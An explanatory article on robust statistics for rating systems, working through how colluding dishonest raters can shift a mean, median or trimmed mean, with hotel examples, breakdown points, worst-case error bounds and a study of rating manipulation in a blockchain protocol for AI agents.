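# How far dishonest raters can shift an aggregate score: bounds from robust statistics

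## What does it mean for a rating system to tolerate dishonest raters?

A rating system collects scores from many people and combines them into a single number, such as a seller's star rating or a hotel's grade. Both the number and the rule that produces it are called the *aggregate*, and the most common rule is the plain average. Some raters lie, and some of those who lie work together. Robust statistics, a branch of statistics that developed in the 1960s, studies how to make estimates from data that is partly wrong. Its theorems give limits on how far a given share of false ratings can move the number.

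Suppose 100 honest raters have scored a seller on a scale of one to five, and their average is 3.0. Ten accounts working together then each give five stars. The total rises from 300 to 350 and the count from 100 to 110, so the average becomes 350/110, or 3.18. The ten accounts cannot raise it further, because five is the highest possible score. This limit holds for every strategy they could use, so calculating it requires no assumptions about how dishonest raters behave.

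Whether an error of 0.18 stars matters depends on how the score is used. It is enough to lift this seller past a rival with an honest score of 3.1. A method's *tolerance*, written τ, is the largest error it can make and still count as successful. With these ten accounts, the plain average succeeds if τ = 0.2 but fails if τ = 0.1.

### What the dishonest raters can do

A rater here is any person, program, or account that submits scores. The ten accounts may belong to ten people or to one person, and the sum is the same either way. An *identity* is an account that the system counts as one rater, whoever controls it.

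Security researchers use the term *threat model* for a description of what attackers know and can do. The usual one in this field is generous to the attacker. The system operator does not know which raters are dishonest. The dishonest raters know the aggregate, read the honest ratings before they submit their own, and coordinate. (The operator may or may not know how many liars there are. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that in most cases this turns out to matter little.)

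In the seller's case, the liars add ratings and leave the honest ones unchanged. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, define this additive attacker as one who inspects n honest data points, then adds up to nε/(1 − ε) points of any value. If n = 100 and ε = 1/11, the attacker can add up to ten points. This formula measures ε as a share of the final dataset. The lecture notes *Some notes on location and scatter functionals* (2005) follow the same convention, using k/(n + k) for k added points and k/n for k replaced ones. Here, ε is the *dishonest share*, the number of dishonest raters divided by the total number of raters. With ten dishonest ratings added to 100 honest ones, ε is 10/110, about 9.1 percent, and the honest share α = 1 − ε is about 90.9 percent.

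An attacker who can replace honest ratings does more damage. A seller might pay off customers who were about to complain, or a thief might take over existing accounts. If ten of the 100 honest raters gave one star and the attacker changes those ratings to fives, the total rises by 40 and the average rises by 0.4, to 3.4. That is more than double the earlier shift from the same number of accounts, because each account removes a bad score as well as adding a good one.

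*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes three attackers, one who adds points, one who deletes them and one who replaces them, and notes that the replacer can imitate the other two. He imitates deletion by overwriting a rating with a blank, and addition by overwriting ratings picked at random, which leaves a slightly smaller honest sample with his own points mixed in. A guarantee against replacement therefore covers all three attacks, though it may be needlessly pessimistic for a site where nobody can change or delete a rating once it is posted. In the adding and replacing versions, the corrupted dataset is also shuffled before the method receives it, so a rating's position does not reveal who lied. Real platforms have more information, including when an account opened and what else it has rated.

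Seeing the honest ratings first does not help liars who add scores to a plain average, because a five-star rating raises the average most whatever the others wrote. It helps a good deal if they replace honest scores instead. If a briber buys ten customers at random, their honest scores average 3.0, so changing them to fives raises the total by about 20 and the average to about 3.2. A briber who reads the reviews first and buys the ten customers who gave the lowest scores can raise the average to 3.4.

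*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) distinguishes attackers by whether they can see the sample and whether they can coordinate their false points. The strong attacker looks at the sample and then alters a fraction of it. The oblivious attacker must choose the false points before seeing the sample, but those points may depend on one another, as when a group of raters agrees on its reviews before any honest ones appear. In a weaker version, known as the Huber model, the attacker must draw each false point independently of the rest.

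Seeing the honest ratings before posting can give an attacker much more influence. Blanc and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived rule that accepts a sample of zeros and ones if the number of ones is a multiple of 100. An attacker who can see the count controls the outcome completely, while one who cannot barely affects it. They also prove that for additive attacks, which only add data, the gap can always be closed by gathering a larger sample, letting the attacker corrupt it, and running the method on a random part of the result. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) recovers that theorem within a broader framework. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* reports sharp separations between the two kinds of attacker for the task of testing a mean. These findings are compatible because the equivalence lets the method collect polynomially more data,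 while the separations concern how much data it needs. A seller with 110 ratings cannot collect more on demand, so it is prudent to assume that dishonest raters read the existing ratings before posting, as anyone can on most sites.

### Random error and adversarial shift

Even with no liars, the figure of 3.0 is inexact, because the 100 honest raters are a sample of all the customers who might have rated. A different hundred would have produced a slightly different average. If individual honest ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average of 100 independent ratings typically misses the true average by about 1/√100, or 0.1 stars. With 10,000 ratings, the typical miss is 0.01 stars. Adding raters reduces this error because random errors fall on both sides of the true average and largely cancel.

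Adding raters does not reduce the shift caused by dishonest ones if their fraction stays the same. With 10,000 honest raters and 1,000 dishonest ones, ε is still 1/11, and the average again goes from 3.0 to 3.18. At 100 honest ratings, the random error and the adversarial shift were of similar size, but at 10,000 the shift is about eighteen times the random error. A popular seller's score therefore has less random error, but a ring that makes up the same fraction of raters can still move it just as far.

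Kamath gives a theorem of this form. Suppose n honest data points follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a strong attacker replaces a share ε of them, with ε below one third. Then with probability at least 95 percent, the median misses the true centre by at most a constant times (1/√n + ε). The first term shrinks as n grows. The second, which Kamath calls the cost of contamination, remains, and no estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Star ratings do not follow a bell curve, so the constant does not carry over. Many robust estimators also have an error with one part that more data removes and another that it doesn't.

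All this assumes that the *share* of liars is fixed. If the ring is instead limited to ten accounts, 10,000 honest raters reduce its effect to 20/10,010, or 0.002 of a star. Which assumption fits a real platform depends on how easily someone can open new accounts.

### Breakdown point and worst-case shift

The classical measure of robustness is the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of dishonest ratings that can make an aggregate meaningless. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, describes it as the fraction of gross errors at which an estimator becomes "completely unreliable and totally disastrous". For numbers without an upper limit, "disastrous" means that bad data can shift the estimate by any amount. A single false value can do this to an average if it is large enough, while the median can be shifted this way only when about half the data are false.

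Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define the breakdown point as the smallest fraction k/n such that replacing k of the n points can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) instead define it as the largest fraction that can be replaced without this happening. For the median of 101 numbers, the first definition gives 51/101 and the second gives 50/101, a difference of one data point.

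Neither version is much use on a scale of one to five. Davies and Gather's definition requires that two possible values of the estimate can lie any distance apart, but two average star ratings are never more than four stars apart. They acknowledge this difficulty with bounded spaces and cite their separate work on it for directional data. Under the MIT definition, an estimate that cannot leave a closed, bounded range "trivially has breakdown point 1", the best possible value. The plain average therefore has the best possible breakdown point when scores are limited to one through five, even though it has the worst on an unbounded scale.

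The cap on scores does help, since it prevents one liar from submitting a million stars. But the perfect mark would also apply to a system in which 99 of 100 raters lie and raise a seller's average from 1.0 to 4.96. Redefining breakdown as forcing the top score doesn't help much. The average would then look more robust than the median, because an average equals 5.0 only if every rating is a five, while a median reaches five once more than half of the ratings are fives. Yet the liars have usually got what they wanted long before the score reaches 5.0.

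On a bounded scale, the *worst-case shift*, which statisticians call maximum bias, is a more useful measure than the breakdown point. Let T be the aggregate, X the honest ratings and m the number of ratings that dishonest raters control. The worst-case shift b(m) is the largest value of |T(X′) − T(X)| over every dataset X′ that those raters can produce. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, lets X′ range over all datasets that differ from X in at most m points, and defines the breakdown point as the largest m/n for which b(m) is finite, where n is the number of ratings. The breakdown point therefore shows when b(m) becomes infinite but not how large it is before then, and Loh calls it "a very rough notion". With star ratings b(m) is always finite, so the useful information is its size.

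In the seller's case, ten added ratings can shift the average by at most 0.18 in either direction, because 3.0 is the middle of the scale. If the seller's honest average were 4.5 instead, ten false ratings of 5 would raise it by less than 0.05, but ten false ratings of 1 would lower it by 0.32. The worst-case shift would then be 0.32, and a rival would have much more to gain from the ring than the seller would. The shift therefore depends on the honest ratings as well as on ε. A bound may hold for every possible set of honest ratings, or it may be smaller because it assumes something about them.

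The term "breakdown point" is still useful in a looser sense, to mean the share of dishonest raters at which a score stops carrying information about honest opinion. This looser definition applies to any rating scale.

### Where the ideas come from

The founders of the field had accidents in mind. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, traces the decisive step to a 1960 paper in which the American statistician John Tukey put a question to his readers and told them to turn over two pages for the answer, after long and careful thought. There are two common ways to measure how spread out data are, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation. For perfect bell-curve data the standard deviation is the better one; the other is only 88 percent as efficient. Tukey mixed in a few values from a second bell curve, centred on the same point but three times as wide, and asked what happens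 to that advantage. It vanishes once the stray values make up 0.0018 of the data, about two in a thousand. (Tukey printed 0.018. The correction is due to the Swiss statistician Peter Huber.)

Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with seeing the general problem, that standard methods are extremely sensitive to departures that look negligible. He notes that others had seen parts of it earlier, including Simon Newcomb in 1886 and Arthur Eddington in 1914. In Huber's own 1964 model, as Hampel summarises it, each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and may be anything with probability ε. Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis. Davies and Gather credit the finite-sample version, which needs no probability theory, to David Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983. That version is the closest to a rating page with 110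 actual scores, ten of which are false.

Hampel's list of data problems includes misplaced decimal points and copying errors. He reckoned that 5 to 10 percent wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception", and cited a spot check of a clinic's medical records that found 8 to 12 percent. These errors are accidental, but the same mathematics applies to dishonest raters because it lets a bad value be anything at all, including a lie. However, the older model assumes that bad values arrive independently, and only later work allowed for an attacker who can see the data.

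Huber came to think that people overemphasized the breakdown point. In his 2002 paper, he wrote that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50 percent was just as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5 percent. He named his own paper with Donoho among the causes of this overemphasis.

### What the guarantees assume

The seller's case has one item and one score per rater. When raters score many items, a ring that promotes fifty sellers leaves fifty sets of matching ratings, and an operator can look for that pattern. But having many items also creates a weakness, because liars who make up one percent of a platform's raters can outnumber the honest raters of a café that only four people have reviewed. The café's score depends on the share of liars among its own raters, which in that case is far above one percent.

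Guarantees also differ in how much agreement they assume among honest raters. If honest scores cluster, a distant score is suspect. But if half the guests love a hotel and half hate it, a score's distance from the others is only weak evidence of dishonesty, and a method that discards outlying scores may discard honest ones. Hampel gave a similar warning about incomes. He thought robust methods did not apply when the variation is real and the goal is the average over everybody. Apart from finding a suitable model, he thought one could only take great care with the extremes and "otherwise hope and pray".

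Some results assume that the operator has a few ratings known to be honest, for instance from inspectors it employs. These ratings matter most when honest raters are a minority, because the largest group of matching scores may then come from dishonest raters working together.

Any bound stated in terms of ε assumes that something limits ε. If new accounts are free, the person behind the ten accounts can open a hundred and raise the seller's average from 3.0 to 4.0.

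## How far can dishonest raters move a mean, a median or a trimmed mean?

Assume for now that ε is limited, for example by a rule that only paying guests may post. How far dishonest raters can shift the score then depends on the aggregate used. Suppose a hotel has 100 honest ratings: 10 one-star, 10 two-star, 20 three-star, 30 four-star and 30 five-star. A competitor adds 25 one-star ratings, so ε = 25/125 = 0.2.

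### The mean

Let μ be the honest mean and v the average of the false ratings. Honest ratings make up a share 1 − ε of the final list and false ones a share ε, so the new mean is

(1 − ε)μ + εv = μ + ε(v − μ).

False ratings shift the mean most when they are at an end of the scale, so the worst-case shift is ε times the distance from the honest mean to that end. The hotel's honest mean is 3.60, which is 2.6 stars above the bottom. The competitor's ratings lower it by 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52, to 3.08.

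The same equation can be rearranged to give the number of false ratings an attack needs. Moving the mean of n honest ratings from μ to t takes n(μ − t)/(t − v) false ratings of value v, rounded up. Garcin, Faltings and Jurca (2009), in *Aggregating Reputation Feedback*, work this out for a hotel with 100 ratings averaging 4.5, where 17 one-star ratings bring the mean down to 4. With 1,000 honest ratings it would take 167, about the same share.

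Even one dishonest rater can move the mean. A single false one-star rating lowers this hotel's score by 0.026, and a second lowers it by almost as much.

### The median

The median is the middle entry of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle entries if the count is even. Suppose m false ratings all lie below the n honest ones. The list has n + m entries, so its middle is at about position (n + m)/2. The first m positions hold false ratings, so the middle is at about position (n − m)/2 among the honest ones. Without the false ratings it would be at about n/2, so each false rating moves the middle down by half a place.

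Dividing by n, and using m/n = ε/(1 − ε), turns positions into quantiles. (The 0.44 quantile, or 44th percentile, is the rating that 44 percent of honest raters did not exceed.) False ratings at the bottom push the median down to the honest quantile

(1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε),

and false ratings at the top push it up to

1/(2(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.1 these are the 44th and 56th percentiles. At ε = 0.2 they are the 37.5th and 62.5th, and at ε = 0.4 the 17th and 83rd. As ε approaches one half they spread to the lowest and highest honest ratings, and beyond one half the attackers choose the median themselves. (No other aggregate can promise much at that point either.)

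Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, applies the upper formula to honest data that follow a bell curve. If a tenth of the data is false, the median moves by at most about 0.14 standard deviations, however extreme the false values are. If attackers replace honest ratings instead of adding to them, each false rating can move the middle by up to one whole place, because it removes a rating from one side and adds one to the other. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that the median then stays between the honest quantiles 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, apart from a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n. At ε = 0.1, these are the 40th and 60th percentiles.

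A false rating's effect on the median depends only on which side of the median it falls. A false one-star rating shifts the median no further than a false two-star rating would, provided both lie below the final median.

The hotel's median still falls from 4 to 3. The list now has 125 entries, so the middle one is the 63rd. The ones fill positions 1 to 35, the twos 36 to 45 and the threes 46 to 65. The bound holds, because the 37.5th percentile of the honest ratings is a three. But when ratings come only in whole stars, a shift of a few percentiles can move the median by a whole star, and here the median fell nearly twice as far as the mean.

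With 19 false ratings instead of 25, the median would have shifted less than the mean, staying at 4 while the mean fell by 0.42. The twentieth false rating lowers the median to 3.5 and the twenty-first lowers it to 3, where it stays until the ring has 60 accounts. On a star scale the median moves in jumps, so whether it shifts less than the mean depends on how close the number of false ratings is to a jump.

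### The trimmed mean

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, define it as the average of the n − 2k values left after discarding the k smallest and the k largest of n values. Setting k = 0 gives the plain mean, and the largest possible k gives the median. A 20 percent trimmed mean discards a fifth of the ratings from each end.

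Suppose m false ratings arrive at the bottom of the list and m is no larger than k. The lower cut then removes all m of them along with the k − m lowest honest ratings, and the upper cut removes the k highest honest ratings. Only honest ratings remain in the average, although the selection is lopsided. If m is larger than k, at least one false rating gets through, and on a scale without limits a single survivor can take the average anywhere. Protection against unbounded values therefore lasts only while ε is below the fraction cut from each end. (At exact equality the cut still just suffices, if the counts come out whole.)

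Oliveira and colleagues prove the version for replaced ratings. When m is at most k, the corrupted score lies between two averages of the original honest data. The lower average leaves out the k − m lowest values and the k + m highest, and the upper average leaves out the k + m lowest and the k − m highest.

Before the attack, a 20 percent trim of the hotel's ratings removes the ones, the twos and 20 of the fives. The other 60 ratings average 3.83. After the attack there are 125 ratings, so the trim removes 25 from each end. It removes 25 one-star ratings, as many as the competitor added, but also 25 five-star ratings from satisfied guests. The remaining 10 ones, 10 twos, 20 threes, 30 fours and 5 fives average 235/75, or 3.13.

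So the trimmed mean dropped by 0.70, compared with 0.52 for the plain mean. Trimming removed the false ratings, but it also removed an equal number of ratings from the other end, which in this case were honest fives.

The ranking changes a little if each result is measured from the honest mean of 3.60 instead of from that method's own starting point. After the attack, the trimmed mean is 0.47 below the honest mean, the plain mean 0.52 below and the median 0.60 below. The trimmed mean is closest because it was 0.23 above the honest mean before any dishonest ratings were added. The median was 0.40 above. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* notes that for skewed data the median does not estimate the mean, so an operator who switches to the median also changes what the score measures.

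If the competitor could instead change 20 of the hotel's five-star ratings to ones, ε would again be 0.2, and none of the three methods would do better than before. The mean would fall to 2.80, the trimmed mean to 2.83 and the median to 3. The trimmed mean would equal the lower limit that Oliveira and colleagues give.

The operator also has to choose k, the number of ratings to cut from each end. Oliveira and colleagues prove a guarantee when k is the number of false ratings plus a small allowance for chance. If the guarantee may fail with probability δ, the allowance is ln(4/δ), rounded up. With 100 ratings, 10 of them false, and a 5 percent risk of failure, the operator cuts 15 from each end. No method can improve on the resulting error by more than a constant factor, even for data with very heavy tails. But choosing k this way requires knowing ε, the fraction of ratings that are false,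 which they list as a drawback. If the operator guesses too low and sets k below the number of false ratings, those ratings can move the trimmed mean any distance on an unbounded scale.

Underestimating the share of dishonest ratings has a smaller effect on a star scale. If the competitor posts 40 one-star ratings, a 20 percent trim removes 28 of them and leaves the other 12. The score falls to 2.76, which is lower than the plain mean of 2.86, because each of those 12 has more weight among the 84 ratings left after trimming than it would among all 140.

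Financial markets relied for years on an interest rate, Libor, that was this kind of average. Its administrators took figures from 18 banks, dropped the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other ten. Four banks acting together could still shift the rate slightly, but not outside the range of the honest figures. For example, a bank whose honest figure belonged in the middle ten could submit an absurdly high one instead. The administrators would discard it, but the lowest of the four high figures they would otherwise have dropped would then replace the bank's honest figure in the average.

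### Unbounded scores and concentrated opinion

The hotel is a hard case for robust methods because its honest ratings are spread widely over a short scale. If the scale had no endpoints, the result would be very different.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a protocol that lets anyone publish ratings of AI agents on public blockchains. The protocol accepts scores from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, and its built-in summary function returns a plain mean. One extra report of (n + 1)t − nμ moves the mean of n reports from μ to a target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 reports with an average of 99.9, so a single report of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

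The same report would move the median by half a place in a list of 1,553. A trimmed mean that dropped just one report from each end would remove it, along with one honest high score. This is the situation that robust statistics was built for, and the advantage over the mean is overwhelming. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the protocol switch to a median or trimmed mean, enforce a fixed range for each type of score, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. (One reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.)

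A fixed range alone would stop the absurd report, but not ordinary ballot-stuffing. Xiong and colleagues took the scores that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100 and asked how many extra ratings of 100 an agent would need to raise its mean to 90. The median agent on each of the three blockchains needed one, and between 68 and 88 percent of agents needed five or fewer. Most agents have very few ratings, with an average of 4.3 on the Base blockchain. A median is therefore vulnerable too, because five colluding raters can outvote four honest ones.

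Robust methods can also resist false ratings much better than the mean on a star scale if honest raters mostly agree. Suppose 80 of 100 guests give a hotel four stars, ten give three and ten give five. Twenty-five false one-star ratings lower the mean from 4.00 to 3.40. The 20 percent trimmed mean falls only to 3.87, because the honest ratings it discards are mostly fours and differ little from those that remain. The median doesn't move, and shifting it would take 80 false one-star ratings.

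### Divided opinion

Now suppose that 52 guests gave five stars and 48 gave one. The median is 5 and the mean is 3.08. Five more one-star ratings bring the count to 53 ones and 52 fives. The median drops from 5 to 1, the full length of the scale, while the mean falls to 2.98.

With ε at 4.8 percent, the bound guarantees that the median stays above roughly the 47.5th percentile of honest ratings. The guarantee is correct but useless here, because the 47.5th percentile is a 1 and the 50th is a 5. Nick Cox gives a smaller example in an answer on the statistics forum Cross Validated. With three 1s and three 5s, the mean and the median are both 3. Adding another 1 or 5 moves the median to that value but moves the mean by only 0.29. Cox credits the point to a 1977 textbook by Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey.

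Trimming also makes the shift larger here, though only mildly. Trimming 20 percent from each end removes equal numbers of ones and fives, so the difference in size between the two camps stays the same but is divided by a smaller total. The trimmed mean falls from 3.13 to 2.97. That shift of 0.17 is 5/3 of the plain mean's 0.10, because trimming leaves 60 percent of the ratings and 1/(1 − 0.4) = 5/3.

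| Honest ratings | False one-star ratings | Mean | Median | 20% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 threes, 80 fours, 10 fives | 25 | 4.00 → 3.40 | 4 → 4 | 4.00 → 3.87 |
| 10 ones, 10 twos, 20 threes, 30 fours, 30 fives | 25 | 3.60 → 3.08 | 4 → 3 | 3.83 → 3.13 |
| 48 ones, 52 fives | 5 | 3.08 → 2.98 | 5 → 1 | 3.13 → 2.97 |

Loh shows that if honest ratings have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, no estimator that shifts with the data when every rating changes by the same amount has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. This does not contradict the last row, because the ratings of a hotel that half its guests love and half hate have two peaks, so the theorem doesn't apply.

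Ratings can also split into two groups when raters are confused about the scale. Among the blockchain reports that Xiong and colleagues collected, 19 on Ethereum were labelled "review". Some reviewers had apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. The 19 reports had a median of 4, an upper quartile of 86 and a mean of 36.5. Adding ten false reports of 100 would raise the mean to 58 and the median to at least 86.

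An operator can check for this danger without knowing who lied. If a share ε of the posted ratings is false, deleting them shifts the median's position in the posted list by at most ε/2, so the honest median lies between the posted quantiles (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. For the first hotel, with ε = 0.2, those are the 40th and 60th percentiles of the 125 posted ratings, a three and a four. The operator can't tell which of these is the honest median, but can rule out a two. For the divided hotel, the same check gives a one and a five, so it would be more sensible to publish the whole distribution than any median.

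The median and the trimmed mean resist dishonest raters much better than the mean when scores have no ceiling or when honest raters mostly agree, but they can do worse when the scale is short and opinion is split. They are therefore not safe defaults for star ratings. A regularised median, which pulls the score towards a default value, can reduce the median's jumps when opinion is split.

### Tests on real ratings

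Garcin and colleagues tested several aggregates on about 66,000 real hotel reviews, which they collected from a popular travel site in July 2007. The reviews covered up to 100 hotels in each of Boston, Las Vegas, New York and Sydney. The researchers ranked each city's hotels by the mean, by a weighted mean that favoured recent reviews, by the median and by the mode (the most common rating). Then they added fake five-star reviews to one hotel at a time until its rank changed. The table gives the average number of fake reviews needed.

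| Aggregate | Boston | Las Vegas | New York | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 3.3 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Median | 10.3 | 40.6 | 22.6 | 3.6 |
| Mode | 9.0 | 23.9 | 22.3 | 3.7 |

Moving the median took between two and eight times as many fake reviews as moving the mean. The weighted mean was the easiest to manipulate, presumably because the fake reviews were also the newest and so had the largest weights.

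This is evidence for the median, but it measures only how many fakes it takes to first change a hotel's rank, not the worst-case shift in its score. A hotel whose mean rises just past one neighbour's has gained much less than a hotel whose median jumps from 4 to 5 and passes every other hotel rated 4. Ties also complicate the comparison, because a median on a five-point scale has very few possible values and many hotels share one. Garcin and colleagues ranked tied hotels by their number of reviews, so fakes can lift a hotel past a rival by adding to its review count without changing its median. Some of the 40.6 fakes in Las Vegas may therefore reflect gaps between review counts rather than the median's resistance.

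They also state that changing the median of a hotel with 100 ratings takes at least 101 malicious ones. That is roughly right if all 100 guests gave the same score, but five were enough for the divided hotel. They make the same claim for the mode, but fewer than half the guests may have given the most common score, and a ring only has to make another score more common. The first hotel's honest ratings include 30 fours and 30 fives, and their rule for ties picks the lower, so its mode is 4. The competitor's 25 ratings bring the number of ones to 35, and the mode falls to 1.

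Switching the ranking from the mean to the median moved hotels by an average of about ten places, even without any fake reviews. For a hotel near the top of the list, the choice of formula may matter more than five fake reviews.

Garcin and colleagues also preferred the median because it gives honest people less reason to exaggerate. Suppose five ratings average 4 and a sixth guest thinks the score should be 3. Under the mean, an honest 3 brings the score to 3.83, while an exaggerated 1 brings it to 3.5, closer to what the guest wants. Under the median, exaggeration never helps a guest who wants the score as close as possible to one preferred value. Economists call such a rule *strategyproof*. Using the median could reduce extreme ratings from ordinary customers, but it does not restrain a ring that wants a competitor to have one star, because the ring can submit its preferred score without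 exaggerating.

There are few later tests, and they mostly address related questions. In a companion experiment, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2009), in *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, added 144 fake profiles to a film recommender with 943 real users. When the system predicted a person's ratings from those of similar users, the median kept promoted films out of the recommendations better than the mean did. When it used the person's own ratings of similar films instead, choosing the median or the mean made no noticeable difference to the attack. They suggest that this is because a single user's ratings are less likely to contain outliers.

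*Robust Reputation Independence in Ranking Systems for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (2022) simulated attackers who made up 10 to 35 percent of an item's voters. Some gave the target the highest rating and random other items the lowest, and others did the reverse. A reputation-weighted ranking was more robust than the plain average, but the paper did not compare it with the median. Xiong and colleagues calculated how far real agents' means could be shifted, and recommended the median without testing it on the same data. The direct test would take real ratings of items on which honest people agree and items on which they don't, add the same share of dishonest raters to each, and measure how far every aggregate moves.

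## What share of dishonest raters can any aggregate tolerate?

No rule for combining ratings can avoid every error, because two honest crowds with different opinions can end up with exactly the same posted ratings once dishonest raters add theirs. A cleverer rule might still do better than the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, each of which does badly on at least one hotel.

### The one-half barrier

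Suppose a hotel has 200 ratings, 100 ones and 100 fives, and the rating site's operator knows that exactly half the raters are dishonest. The guests may have hated the hotel and its owner bought the fives, or they may have loved it and a competitor bought the ones. The ratings are identical in both cases, so any aggregate gives the same score. The honest mean is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, so that score is wrong by at least two stars in one of them.

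A rule that always answers 3, without reading a single review, is never wrong by more than two stars either. So at ε = 1/2 no aggregate can guarantee more than a rule that ignores the ratings. Extra raters don't help as long as the ring grows with the crowd, and neither does a more sophisticated method, because the argument assumes nothing about how the rule works. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, give the general version, in which the fake data look exactly like the real data except for a large shift. (They get past the barrier by returning a short list of answers, at least one of them accurate.)

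This barrier applies only in the worst case, when the dishonest raters imitate a plausible crowd, as a competent ring will do. If all 200 ratings were fives, the honest mean would have to be 5, even if half the raters were dishonest.

Statisticians usually state the result in terms of the breakdown point, which requires a condition on the aggregate. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove that the maximum breakdown point is one half for any aggregate that rises by c when c is added to every rating. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a short argument that starts with an even number of ratings. One altered list raises the first half of them by c, and another lowers the second half by c. Every rating in the first list is then c higher than in the second, so their aggregates differ by exactly c. At least one aggregate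 must therefore be at least c/2 from the original, although each list alters only half the ratings. On an unbounded scale, c can be as large as the attacker likes.

Without the condition, the limit disappears. An aggregate that always returns the same number, which Oja calls "stupid", has a breakdown point of 1. The condition can't hold for star ratings, because a five-star rating can't go up by a star, so the size of the error is still what matters for them.

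### Damage below one half

Errors are unavoidable at smaller shares too. Suppose a hotel has 100 posted ratings, 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, and 10 of them are dishonest. If all 10 dishonest ratings are thumbs up, the honest guests gave 40 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, an approval rate of 44.4 percent. If all 10 are thumbs down, the honest approval rate is 55.6 percent. The posted ratings are the same in both cases, so they can't show which rate is correct.

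In general, let a share p of one honest crowd vote up and a larger share q of another. Liars who all vote up in the first case and down in the second produce the same data if

(1 − ε)p + ε = (1 − ε)q,

which gives q − p = ε/(1 − ε). Whatever number an aggregate returns, it misses one of the two by at least half that gap, ε/(2(1 − ε)). On a scale of one to five everything is four times as wide, so at ε = 0.1 the unavoidable error is 0.22 stars.

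This also works when the crowds' votes aren't all at the extremes. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states the general principle that liars who supply a share ε of all ratings can make two crowds indistinguishable if the *total variation distance* between the crowds is at most ε/(1 − ε). That distance is the smallest share of one crowd's ratings that would have to change to produce the other's. The bound comes from overlaying the two crowds' bar charts and keeping the taller bar at each star level. If each chart's bars add up to 1 and the distance is d, the combined chart's bars add up to 1 + d. The combined chart contains either crowd in full, and the liars must supply the rest, which is a share d/(1 + d) of the total. Setting that share equal to ε gives d = ε/(1 − ε). Ones and fives do the most damage because they are furthest apart.

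An operator who knows ε can attain this limit by correcting the plain mean. The observed mean is again (1 − ε)μ + εv, and on a 0-to-1 scale the average false rating v may be anything from 0 to 1. So the honest mean μ lies somewhere between (observed mean − ε)/(1 − ε) and (observed mean)/(1 − ε). The midpoint of that range is

(observed mean − ε/2)/(1 − ε),

and it can't be wrong by more than half the range's width, which is ε/(2(1 − ε)). On a star scale the same correction is (observed mean − 3ε)/(1 − ε). It amounts to assuming that the liars averaged three stars.

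For the seller whose 100 honest ratings average 4.5, ten false ones put the plain mean off by 0.32 and ten false fives by less than 0.05. The corrected mean is 4.30 in the first case and 4.70 in the second, wrong by 0.20 both times, so the correction evens out the two risks. (Sampling error comes on top, so the operator needs many raters to get close to the limit.)

| Dishonest share ε | Smallest worst-case error any aggregate can guarantee | Worst-case error of the plain mean |
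|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 stars | 0.04 stars |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The plain mean has a worst-case error of 4ε stars, which is at most twice the smallest that any rule can guarantee. If attackers replace honest ratings instead of adding to them, no rule has a smaller worst-case error than the mean. For example, if 50 ones and 50 fives are posted and attackers altered 10 of them, the original ratings could have been 60 ones and 40 fives, or 40 ones and 60 fives. Those two means are 0.8 stars apart, so any rule will be off by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases, and the plain mean is never off by more than that. To guarantee a smaller error, the operator has to know something about the honest raters.

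### Resilience

The most useful thing to know is that honest raters mostly agree. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, isolate the property that matters, which is that deleting any small part of the honest ratings barely moves their mean. More exactly, a set of ratings is resilient with radius ρ at deletion level η if every subset containing at least a share 1 − η of them has a mean within ρ of the whole set's mean. (They also allow a centre slightly different from the mean.)

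For the earlier hotel with 10 threes, 80 fours and 10 fives, deleting ten ratings can shift the mean by at most 0.11, which happens when all the threes or all the fives are removed. For the hotel with 48 ones and 52 fives, deleting ten ones shifts the mean by 0.23.

A limit on the standard deviation s is enough to make ratings resilient. Suppose someone deletes a share ε of them, and the deleted ratings average D above the overall mean. The rest must then average K below it, where (1 − ε)K = εD, or the total would not balance. The variance s² is at least the part that comes from the gap between the two groups:

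s² ≥ εD² + (1 − ε)K².

Putting D = (1 − ε)K/ε into this gives s² ≥ K²(1 − ε)/ε, and so

K ≤ s√(ε/(1 − ε)).

The hotel where most guests gave four stars has s = 0.45, so at ε = 0.1 the formula gives an upper bound of 0.15 on the shift. The actual maximum is 0.11. The two are equal when the deleted ratings all have one value and the remaining ratings all have another.

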